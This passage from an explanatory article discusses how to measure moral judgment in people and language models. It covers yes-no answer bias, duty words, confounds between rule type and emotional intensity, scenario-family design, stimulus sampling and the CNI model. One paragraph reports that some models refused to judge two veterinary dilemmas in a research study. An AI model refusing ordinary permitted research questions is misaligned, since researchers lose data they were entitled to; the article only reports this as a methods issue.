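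People respond to these words too, but less strongly. A hundred participants rated how much sentences implied an obligation. Adding "must" to everyday sentences raised their average rating from 1.90 to 3.33 on a scale from 1 to 5, while GPT-4o's score rose from 0.10 to 4.90 on a scale from 0 to 5. Because the scales differ, the rises are easier to compare as a share of the available range, which was about 36% for people and 96% for GPT-4o.

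The models' answers are mistaken only if the question is whether the speaker really has a duty. Park and colleagues interpret the answers as a bias, since nobody has a duty to add protein powder to a shake. But "deontic" can also describe what a sentence expresses, and "I must put protein powder in her shake" expresses an obligation even if none exists, so a linguist might well answer 1.

The results for other questions support this objection to some extent. When Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence required compliance in all cases, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Exaone-8B almost never answered yes for the everyday sentences, with or without a duty word. Other models answered yes more often when the duty word was present. When the prompt included two positive and two negative examples and an instruction to reason, the average rate of yes answers for everyday sentences with duty words fell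 from 88% to 28%, while the rate for the role sentences stayed at 95%. The models could therefore often distinguish a duty word from an actual duty once the prompt made clear what counted as a duty.

The experiment closest to moral judgment used 110 conflicts. In one, someone has promised to volunteer at a food bank, but a family emergency calls them out of town. Park and colleagues asked models whether the person still had to keep the promise. Adding "must" made little difference and did not consistently raise the share of yes answers. The word strongly affects how models classify a sentence, but this experiment provides no good evidence that it affects their judgments about what a person should do.

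Adding "must" can also change the facts a sentence implies, much as adding remorse can. "I must keep the samples sealed" suggests that the laboratory has a rule requiring this, while "I keep the samples sealed" does not. A more direct test would ask the model, after each version, how wrong it would be to leave the samples open or to leave out the protein powder. If the model rates leaving out the powder as no worse after "I must", the word has changed only the label the model gives the sentence.

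### When the form of the question changes the answer

Rewording the question can change a model's verdict even when the scenario stays the same. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes models that tended to answer "no" even when a logically equivalent question called for "yes". Huang (2026) investigated the cause of such answers in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. A model could favor or avoid "yes" because of the verdict it expresses, the word itself, or its position, which is usually first in the list of options.

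Huang gave 20 dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, some of them with several reasoning settings. The models said whether they approved of a course of action, such as sacrificing one person for the greater good, and separately whether they opposed it. A model with a settled view that says yes to the first question should say no to the second. Let *p*₊ be how often a model endorses the sacrifice when it has to say "yes" to do so, and *p*₋ how often it endorses it when it has to say "no". The bias is then

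*b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋

and a consistent model scores zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91 when "yes" came first on the list. This is possible only if it answered "no" at least 91% of the time to both questions. Asked whether it approved of the sacrifices, it seemed to reject nearly all of them, and asked whether it opposed them, it seemed to accept nearly all of them. Some of its answers were unusable, so the exact figure is uncertain.

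Reversing the order of the options separates the effect of the word from the effect of its position. For Sonnet 4.5, Huang attributed −0.70 of the bias to the word "no" and −0.21 to a preference for the last option. When "no" comes first, the two effects oppose each other, and the bias shrinks to −0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49.

Readers could easily mistake biases this large for moral differences. Suppose one study asks Sonnet 4.5 whether it approves of killing the gang's leader in a plain scenario, and another asks whether it opposes killing him in an emotional one. The model would seem far more willing to kill in the emotional scenario, and a reader might attribute this to the hostages' screams. Asking the same question about both versions mostly prevents this error. Sauter and Schirmer also averaged over both orders of the options, as Shaw and colleagues did in their short scenarios.

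Using the same question does not solve everything, because a model that almost always says "no" has little room to respond to emotion and may seem robust when it is not. Huang describes this with a formula for the probability that a model endorses the sacrifice:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + *m*)/*s*))

Here θ is how strongly the model favours the sacrifice, *m* is the push from the form of the question, and *s* is how gradually its answers change near the point of indifference. The formula can also describe a push from emotional wording. If a vivid phrase adds a push of 0.1, the probability rises by these amounts:

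| Starting view | Abrupt model (*s* = 0.05) | Gradual model (*s* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly against (θ = −0.5) | Less than 0.1 points | 4 points |
| Undecided (θ = 0) | 38 points | 5 points |

The emotional push is the same in all four cases. The abrupt model would seem unaffected by emotional wording in a study that used only dilemmas with a clear answer, and very sensitive to it in a study that used only close calls.

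Some newer models have a bias that the usual check misses. GPT-5.6-Luna, without extended reasoning, scored only −0.08 on the yes-no comparison. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the labels A and B and varied their order and meaning, the model had a preference of +0.42 for the affirmative verdict. It tended to approve when asked whether it approved, and to oppose when asked whether it opposed. Claude Sonnet 5 had a weaker form of the same tendency.

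Two other ways of asking worked better. When models rated each option on a numerical scale, different versions of the question gave fairly similar results, so Saim and Jiang's ratings are less vulnerable to this problem than yes-no answers are. In the other method, models stated their decision in their own words and a second model classified it. Classifiers from two companies agreed on 99.3% of the decisions that both scored, and the results correlated well with the numerical ratings (median r = .87).

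Among these studies, Huang's has the newest models, including Claude Opus 5. The experiments on wording used older ones. Saim and Jiang's newest were GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and Park and colleagues used GPT-4o. It would be risky to infer from their results that later models are either more or less sensitive to wording. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were the least sensitive to an inserted emotion, and Sauter and Schirmer found that newer OpenAI and Anthropic models shifted less than older ones. But in the Llama and DeepSeek families, the newer models shifted more.

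## How can a test isolate each factor?

A researcher who wants to separate the kind of rule from emotional intensity can select scenarios carefully, adjust the results afterwards, or write new scenarios for the purpose. There are four common methods:

| Method | What the researcher does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Selects moral and conventional items with equal intensity ratings | The selected items are unusual, and some have misleading ratings |
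| Statistical adjustment | Keeps all the items and subtracts the estimated effect of intensity | Noisy ratings make the researcher subtract too little |
| Minimal pairs | Changes one phrase and keeps the rest of the text | The phrase also changes another relevant fact |
| Factorial design | Writes every combination of rule and intensity | Some combinations are hard to write without changing the harm |

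### Matching and adjustment

If respondents judge by intensity alone, and each point of intensity adds 0.8 points of wrongness, they will rate moral items with an average intensity of 5 as 2.4 points more wrong than etiquette items with an average intensity of 2. This difference would falsely appear to be an effect of the kind of rule.

Suppose the intensity ratings within each set follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. To match the sets at 3.5, halfway between the averages, a researcher has to use items 1.5 standard deviations from the average of their own set. Only about 7 in 100 items are rated within a quarter of a point of 3.5. The moral violations will be acts like taking a colleague's paper clip, and the breaches of etiquette will be acts like spitting into a glass at dinner. These match in intensity, but the first is trivial and the second is disgusting and strange.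 If people judge the spitting more harshly, the reason may have nothing to do with the difference between morality and etiquette.

The match is also worse than it looks. The reliability of a rating is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between items, as opposed to error. If the reliability is .8, an etiquette item rated 3.5 has an expected true intensity of only

2 + 0.8 × (3.5 − 2) = 3.2

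because some items get a high rating by chance. By the same reasoning, a moral item rated 3.5 has an expected true intensity of 3.8. The "matched" sets still differ by 0.6 points of intensity, which produces a false effect of 0.48. A researcher can detect this by having new people rate the selected items.

A significance test can easily miss a mismatch. With eight items in each set and a standard deviation of 1, a difference of 0.8 points is not significant (*t* = 1.6, *p* = .13), but it would add 0.64 points to the apparent effect of the rule.

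Statistical adjustment avoids discarding most of the items. A regression estimates how much wrongness rises with intensity among items of the same category, then subtracts the corresponding amount from the gap between categories. With perfect ratings, it would find the correct slope of 0.8, subtract 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, and leave nothing. Error in the ratings flattens the slope. If the reliability is .4, the regression finds a slope of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and subtracts only 0.96, so a false effect of 1.44 remains. In general, the false effect is

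2.4 × (1 − reliability)

which is also what matching leaves behind, so neither method gets round the noise in the ratings.

Averaging over several raters reduces the noise. If one person's rating has a reliability of .4, the results are:

| Raters per item | Reliability of the average | False effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .40 | 1.44 |
| 6 | .80 | 0.48 |
| 30 | .95 | 0.11 |

These reliabilities have to hold within each category. A reliability calculated over the whole collection will look better because it includes the large gap between the categories. In this example, if the real differences between items have a standard deviation of 1, a single rating has a reliability of about .68 over both sets together but .40 within each. Averaging removes only errors that vary from rater to rater. If all 30 raters report how activated they feel when the relevant feeling is pity, their average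 will be a precise measure of activation instead of pity.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use ice cream sales to illustrate the problem. On hot days, more people buy ice cream and more people die in swimming pools, but neither causes the other. In a simulation of 120 days, sales and deaths had a correlation of .49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature removed the correlation (−.02). Adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot the day felt, which had a reliability of .40, left a correlation of .33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, they found a spurious link after this second adjustment 92% of the time. They chose .40 because that reliability is fairly typical of a single question in psychology.

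They also calculated how often a study would find a significant effect that a confound fully explains. The rate should be 5%:

| Sample size | Correlation of the confound with the predictor and the outcome | False findings, reliability .4 | False findings, reliability .8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | .6 | 12% | 7% |
| 300 | .4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | .3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | .2 | 76% | 25% |

False findings are most common in the largest samples, even when the correlations are weakest, because a large sample makes even slight leftover confounding detectable. This matters in practice because a researcher can easily collect 30,000 answers from a language model.

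The same error can make ratings of harm and disgust each predict condemnation after adjustment for the other, even if both ratings measure a single reaction. This result therefore doesn't establish that harm and disgust contribute separately. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that two ratings of the same thing would both be significant predictors in more than 65% of studies with 300 people, reliabilities of .8 and a true correlation of .5 with the outcome.

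They recommend structural equation models, which use several questions about the same property to estimate and account for measurement error. They tested this on data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires, each with its own measure of extraversion. The two measures often seemed to predict behaviour independently in ordinary regressions, as if they were different traits, but almost never did in the structural equation models. Researchers who want to adjust for emotional intensity should therefore ask several questions about it. If they ask only one, they have to assume how reliable it is and check whether the result holds for other plausible reliabilities.

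Better measurement does not help if the categories hardly overlap in intensity. Suppose the moral items have intensities from 4 to 6 and the etiquette items from 1 to 3. Using regression to estimate the rule's effect then requires assuming that wrongness rises between 3 and 4 as it does elsewhere. If it rises more steeply there, the estimate will include the extra rise. Better measurement also does not help if emotion is a mediator, because adjusting for emotion removes part of the rule's effect.

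### All four combinations

Minimal pairs and factorial designs avoid some of these problems, because the researcher creates the difference instead of looking for it in existing scenarios. A minimal pair changes only one factor. If the pair is about a mild event, it can show whether people judge a broken promise more harshly than a broken dress code when nothing upsetting happens, but not when the story is distressing. A factorial design covers both situations.

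Suppose respondents give these average wrongness ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Intense | Mild | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moral** | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.25 |
| **Conventional** | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| **Average** | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.25 |

The effect of the category is the difference between the row averages, 5.25 − 3.25 = 2.0. The effect of intensity is the difference between the column averages, 5.0 − 3.5 = 1.5. The interaction measures whether the category matters more in intense scenarios than in mild ones:

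(6.0 − 4.0) − (4.5 − 2.5) = 0

Here each factor has the same effect at both levels of the other. A study that compared only the hitting and pyjamas cases would use the first and last cells and find a difference of 6.0 − 2.5 = 3.5. This difference is the sum of the two effects, and the study could not determine how much each factor contributed.

If the mild moral scenarios had averaged 3.0 instead of 4.5, the effect of the category would be 2.0 in intense scenarios and 0.5 in mild ones. The average effect of 1.25 would not match the effect in either kind of scenario. The rating scale can also produce an interaction like this. If people would rate the intense moral scenarios 8 but the scale stops at 7, the effect of the category will look smaller in intense scenarios than it is.

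Scenarios in the same column of a factorial design can differ in intensity despite sharing a label, so the design still needs ratings to reveal these differences. Suppose readers rate the intensity of the moral scenarios 6 and 3, and that of the conventional scenarios 5 and 2. Within each row, a 3-point difference in intensity accompanies a 1.5-point difference in wrongness, or 0.5 points of wrongness per point of intensity. The moral scenarios are one point more intense than the conventional ones in both columns, so emotion could account for 0.5 of the 2.0 points of wrongness attributed to the category.

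### Writing a scenario family

The four versions should tell almost the same story. One way is to choose an act that breaks a moral rule or a convention depending on a single phrase, such as wearing a red tie:

| | Intense | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral** | Daniel and his sister are in a taxi to a restaurant. They hear on the radio that a fire has killed nine children in their beds. Daniel is wearing a red tie, although he promised his sister not to wear one. His sister sees the tie and says nothing. | Daniel and his sister are in a taxi to a restaurant. They hear on the radio that a school has bought nine benches for its yard. Daniel is wearing a red tie, although he promised his sister not to wear one. His sister sees the tie and says nothing. |
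| **Conventional** | Daniel and his sister are in a taxi to a restaurant. They hear on the radio that a fire has killed nine children in their beds. Daniel is wearing a red tie, although the restaurant tells guests not to wear one. His sister sees the tie and says nothing. | Daniel and his sister are in a taxi to a restaurant. They hear on the radio that a school has bought nine benches for its yard. Daniel is wearing a red tie, although the restaurant tells guests not to wear one. His sister sees the tie and says nothing. |

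All the versions are 49 words long and have the same people, act and ending. Daniel cannot prevent the fire, so readers have no reason to blame him for it. If he had driven past a burning house, readers might condemn him for not stopping, and the intense versions would contain a second offence.

This family of cases is not fully controlled. The sister may feel hurt by the broken promise even if she says nothing, whereas the restaurant's rule does not concern her. This difference in harm is hard to remove, because breaking a promise to someone usually wrongs that person. A promise to a sister may also be a stronger obligation than a restaurant's dress code, so other families should include weak promises and important conventions.

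The emotion also has nothing to do with the tie. The story tests whether background distress changes verdicts, much as the experiments with bitter drinks did, and that distress may have no effect even if anger at Daniel would. A writer could make the act itself more upsetting by adding that the sister's husband was wearing a red tie when he died. Readers would probably find the story sadder, but Daniel would also be causing his sister more pain. Emotion and harm would then change together, and no wording can fully separate them, because the harm is what upsets readers.

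Researchers can vary emotion in several ways, each with a different weakness. Some sets of scenarios can include unrelated background events, others can describe the same facts in vivid or plain language, and others can include an upsetting detail of the act, which also adds harm. If all three methods make judgments harsher by a similar amount, the extra harm is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If only the upsetting detail has an effect, the extra harm remains a plausible explanation.

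Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, used a family design on a larger scale to study how electrical brain stimulation affects judgments of accidents. They varied whether a person intended harm and whether harm occurred. In one family, Steve puts a box on a shelf above Nathan. Steve expects the shelf either to break or to hold, and it then either breaks or holds. The four versions differ by only a few words. Leloup and colleagues wrote 64 such families, or 256 stories, and divided them into four lists. Each list had one version of every family and 16 stories of each type, so nobody read two versions of the same story.

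Several other features were also the same in every story. The harm was always a physical injury caused by an action, not an omission, and the agent never touched the victim or benefited from the act. The two people always had the same gender, and the stories did not mention any relationship between them. The same design would work for kind of rule and emotional intensity. But these stories do not separate harm from emotion, because "Nathan is hurt" is both a worse outcome than "Nathan is OK" and a more upsetting one.

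### Rating the scenarios before the test

The ratings should come from people who do not know the hypothesis and will not take part in the main experiment. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Write more families than the test needs, with all four versions of each.
2. Ask separate groups to rate category, severity, valence, arousal and weirdness, so that an answer about one property does not influence the next. For category, give raters a definition and ask whether the act fits it. For severity, ask how bad the outcome is for those affected, not how wrong the act is.
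3. Before seeing the ratings, decide which families to exclude. For example, exclude a family if fewer than 80% of raters place any version in the intended category, if the intense versions are less than one point more arousing than the mild ones, or if severity differs by more than half a point.
4. Exclude whole families, because dropping single versions would leave different stories in the four cells.
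5. Have new people rate the remaining families, and publish all the ratings.

The question about severity matters because matching the versions for wrongness would remove the difference the experiment is meant to measure. The exclusion rules also must not depend on wrongness ratings from the main experiment, to avoid the circularity that Quintelier and Fessler describe.

If a strict set of rules leaves very few families, the researcher should report how many failed each rule. If almost every family fails because the intense moral version is also more severe, that is evidence that emotion and harm are closely linked in such stories.

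### Treating scenarios as a sample

A result from one family might depend on something peculiar to it, such as what readers think of red ties. In *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, Wells and Windschitl emphasise that using too few stimuli (the items participants respond to) not only limits how far a result generalises but can also leave unclear what the experiment measured. If a test uses only one promise and one dress code, an apparent difference between moral and conventional rules could equally be a difference between family and business matters.

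Clark made a related statistical argument about psycholinguistics in 1973. Words and sentences differ from one another, just as participants do. If an analysis allows for differences between people but not between words, a significant result applies only to the words in the experiment. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny proposed a general solution for their field, using mixed models that treat both participants and stimuli as samples from larger populations. They showed that ignoring either source of variation can seriously bias the results.

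For the example above, such a model has the form

wrongness = 4.25 + 2.0 × category + 1.5 × intensity + person + family + error

where category is +½ for moral and −½ for conventional, and intensity is +½ for intense and −½ for mild. An intense moral scenario therefore gets 4.25 + 1.0 + 0.75 = 6.0. The "person" term allows some people to judge everything harshly, and the "family" term allows some stories to seem worse than others in all four versions. The model should also let the effects of category and intensity vary between people and between families, since a broken promise may matter much more in one story than in another.

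The number of families can limit precision more than the number of people. Suppose the effect of category varies between people with a standard deviation of 2 and between families with a standard deviation of 1.5. Leaving aside other noise, the standard error of the average effect is

√(2²/people + 1.5²/families)

With 400 people and nine families, the standard error is about 0.51, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.2. An analysis that ignored the families would give a standard error of 0.1 and an interval from 1.8 to 2.2. Recruiting 4,000 people would reduce the correct standard error only to 0.50, while using 36 families with the original 400 people would reduce it to 0.27.

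Researchers disagree about how many scenarios are enough. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* cites simulations suggesting that studies may need more than 100 stimuli to detect small effects. Participants may tire of reading so many, so the paper considers designs that show each person only a planned part of the set. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that five to ten stimuli can be more than enough in many situations. He and two colleagues think researchers should worry less about whether their stimuli represent all possible stimuli and more about whether the stimuli have an effect for the hypothesised reason.

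*Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* proposes Mix-and-Match, a reproducible procedure for choosing stimuli. It uses stratified sampling, which divides the possible stimuli into groups and samples from each. In a test of moral judgment, the groups might be promises, theft, insults and physical harm, so that no one kind of act dominates the moral set.

They also propose plotting the effect for each stimulus, along with the variation that chance alone would produce if every stimulus had the same true effect. Simonsohn applied this to a 2022 study of whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret transgression if it was intentional. The difference averaged 0.65 points across 20 pairs of stories, but only 11 pairs showed a significant effect on their own. The largest effect came from a pair about a man who cut himself, either to deal with emotional pain or by accident while chopping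 vegetables. Participants may have wanted to reveal the intentional cutting to get him help, which would be a confound. In the story with the smallest effect, a woman surprised her husband with opera tickets, which hardly seems immoral.

An average effect near zero can be equally misleading. In another study, participants chose Black partners about as often when the partners posed expansively as when they did not (22% and 23%). But they chose one man 47% of the time in the constricted pose and 13% of the time in the expansive one, and pose significantly raised or lowered the rate for about half of the individual partners.

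The disagreement about numbers comes partly from different goals. A few well-chosen families can show that an effect depends on something other than the rule. Suppose the category effect is 1.5 in eight of ten families and 4.0 in the other two. The average is 2.0, but if both exceptions are about children, the researcher should suspect that emotion or vulnerability increases the effect. Estimating the average effect precisely requires more families when the effect varies as much as it did in the calculation above. Tests that separate the rule from emotion need both the plot and enough families for a useful estimate.

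### Additional controls for language models

Tests of language models need the same families and the same human ratings of intensity, along with controls for the form of the question. Huang had models rate each option under 24 conditions, which varied the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), its direction, the wording, and whether the question asked how acceptable or how unacceptable the option was. Each rating came from a separate request, so the model could not see its earlier ratings and make new ones consistent with them.

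For yes-no questions, the researcher can ask each version in two forms, one where "yes" endorses the act and one where "no" does, and average the results. Suppose a model endorses an act 20% of the time in the first form and 80% in the second, for an average of 50%. If the rates for an emotional version are 30% and 90%, the average is 60%, so emotion raised endorsement by 10 points. The researcher also needs to average over both orders of the options. Graded ratings are a useful check because averaging does not remove a preference for the affirmative verdict.

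Sampling a model many times shows how consistently it answers a question, but does not add scenarios. Huang made 1.35 million requests but treated the dilemma as the unit of analysis, with at most 18 dilemmas in each comparison. Asking a model about nine families 1,000 times each makes the averages for those families very stable, but the experiment still has only nine families. Several models from one company are not independent respondents either, because they may share training data and methods.

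If a model refuses to judge the most upsetting moral scenarios and the researcher drops them, the remaining moral set will be milder than planned, which can bring the confound back. Some providers' models refused two veterinary dilemmas, so Huang excluded both from the main analysis for every model, which kept the comparison between models fair. In a test of emotional intensity, the researcher should drop any refused scenario's whole family for all models and report the refusals separately, since they may depend on how upsetting the text is.

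### Process dissociation and the CNI model

A refusal to push the stranger off the footbridge may reflect strong concern for a rule, weak concern for the outcome, or both. Researchers who study sacrificial dilemmas developed two other methods for separating these influences.

Process dissociation compares two types of dilemma. In incongruent ones, a harmful act would bring about more good than harm, so a rule against harm and concern for consequences conflict. In congruent ones, the act would do more harm than good, so both count against it. If *U* is the probability that consequences determine a person's answer, and *D* the probability that the rule does when consequences do not, then

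P(reject | congruent) = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

P(reject | incongruent) = (1 − *U*) × *D*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *U*. Two people who each reject half of the incongruent acts look the same in a traditional test. But if one rejects 90% of the congruent acts and the other 60%, the first has *U* = .40 and *D* = .83, while the second has *U* = .10 and *D* = .56. The first person is more responsive to both consequences and the rule.

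In both types of dilemma, however, following the rule means doing nothing, so a person who simply prefers not to act would seem to care about the rule. *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* addressed this with the CNI model, which adds dilemmas in which a rule requires action. In the standard version of one scenario, a surgeon can kill a patient and use his organs to save others. In the reversed version, another surgeon is about to do this, and the participant can stop him.

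The model has three parameters. *C* is the probability that an answer follows the consequences. If it does not, *N* is the probability that it follows the rule. If it follows neither, *I* is the probability that the person chooses inaction. For an imaginary group with *C* = .30, *N* = .40 and *I* = .60, the model predicts:

| What the rule says about acting | Consequences of acting | Probability of action | Example |
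|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids it | Better | *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 47% |
| Forbids it | Worse | (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 17% |
| Requires it | Better | *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 75% |
| Requires it | Worse | (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 45% |

People are 30 percentage points more likely to act when the consequences favor action, under both kinds of rule, so *C* is 0.30. They are 28 points more likely to act when a rule requires action than when a rule forbids it. This difference equals (1 − *C*) × *N*, so *N* is 0.40. *I* can then be calculated from the 17% who act when both the rule and the consequences oppose action.

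In *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin (2020) object first that a preference for inaction is not separate from deontological judgment. "First, do no harm" is a deontological rule, and anyone who follows it in these dilemmas will usually choose to do nothing.

Their second objection is that the reversed dilemmas, which switch from action to inaction, also change the strength of the rule. The rule against killing a patient is much stronger than any rule requiring someone to stop another surgeon from killing one. The switch may also change the consequences, since stopping a colleague can provoke retaliation and weaken lines of authority, and the colleague may know something that the participant does not. An answer that the model attributes to a rule could therefore reflect concern about consequences. When Baron and Goodwin asked participants which rules and consequences applied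 to the dilemmas, many disagreed with the classification that the model requires.

The model's developers accepted that a general preference for inaction can be deontological, and that their name for *N*, "sensitivity to moral norms", could mislead. But they argued that following a rule that requires action is a different pattern from never acting, and that some factors strengthen one pattern and weaken the other. They regarded the unequal strength of the rules as a finding that the model can capture, as long as the immediate outcome, such as a particular person's death, stays the same. They added that *N* describes how answers change between types of dilemma, not what people consciously think about rules.

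The last point is a good answer to the claim that participants must recognise the intended rule, but not to the objection about consequences. If stopping the surgeon has extra bad effects, the responses of a person who cares only about consequences could still change *N*.

Baron and Goodwin (2021) responded that the model also depends on many "perverse" answers to dilemmas in which the rule and the consequences agree. In the imaginary group, 17% act when both oppose acting, and 25% do nothing when both favour acting. If nobody gave such answers, the model could not estimate *I*. Baron and Goodwin attribute these answers to ambiguous dilemmas. In one, the participant can approve a ransom to guerrillas who will otherwise behead a journalist. The researchers assume that the rule requires approval, but a participant may believe in a rule against paying ransoms. A trait such as psychopathy could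 then affect the parameters by changing how people interpret the dilemmas.

Neither method isolates emotional intensity, because neither varies it. A high *D* or *N* could come from a firm rule or from horror at killing, and killing a patient may be more upsetting to imagine than stopping a surgeon. A researcher could write a vivid and a plain version of every type of dilemma and estimate the parameters for each version. If vivid language raised *I* from .60 to .80 in the imaginary group, the probability of action would fall by about 8 percentage points in all four types. If it raised *N* from .40 to .60 instead, the probability would fall by about 6 points where the rule forbids action and rise by about 8 where the rule requires it. The researcher could then tell whether emotion makes people more reluctant to act or more responsive to the rule, provided that the vivid language did not also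 make the consequences seem worse.
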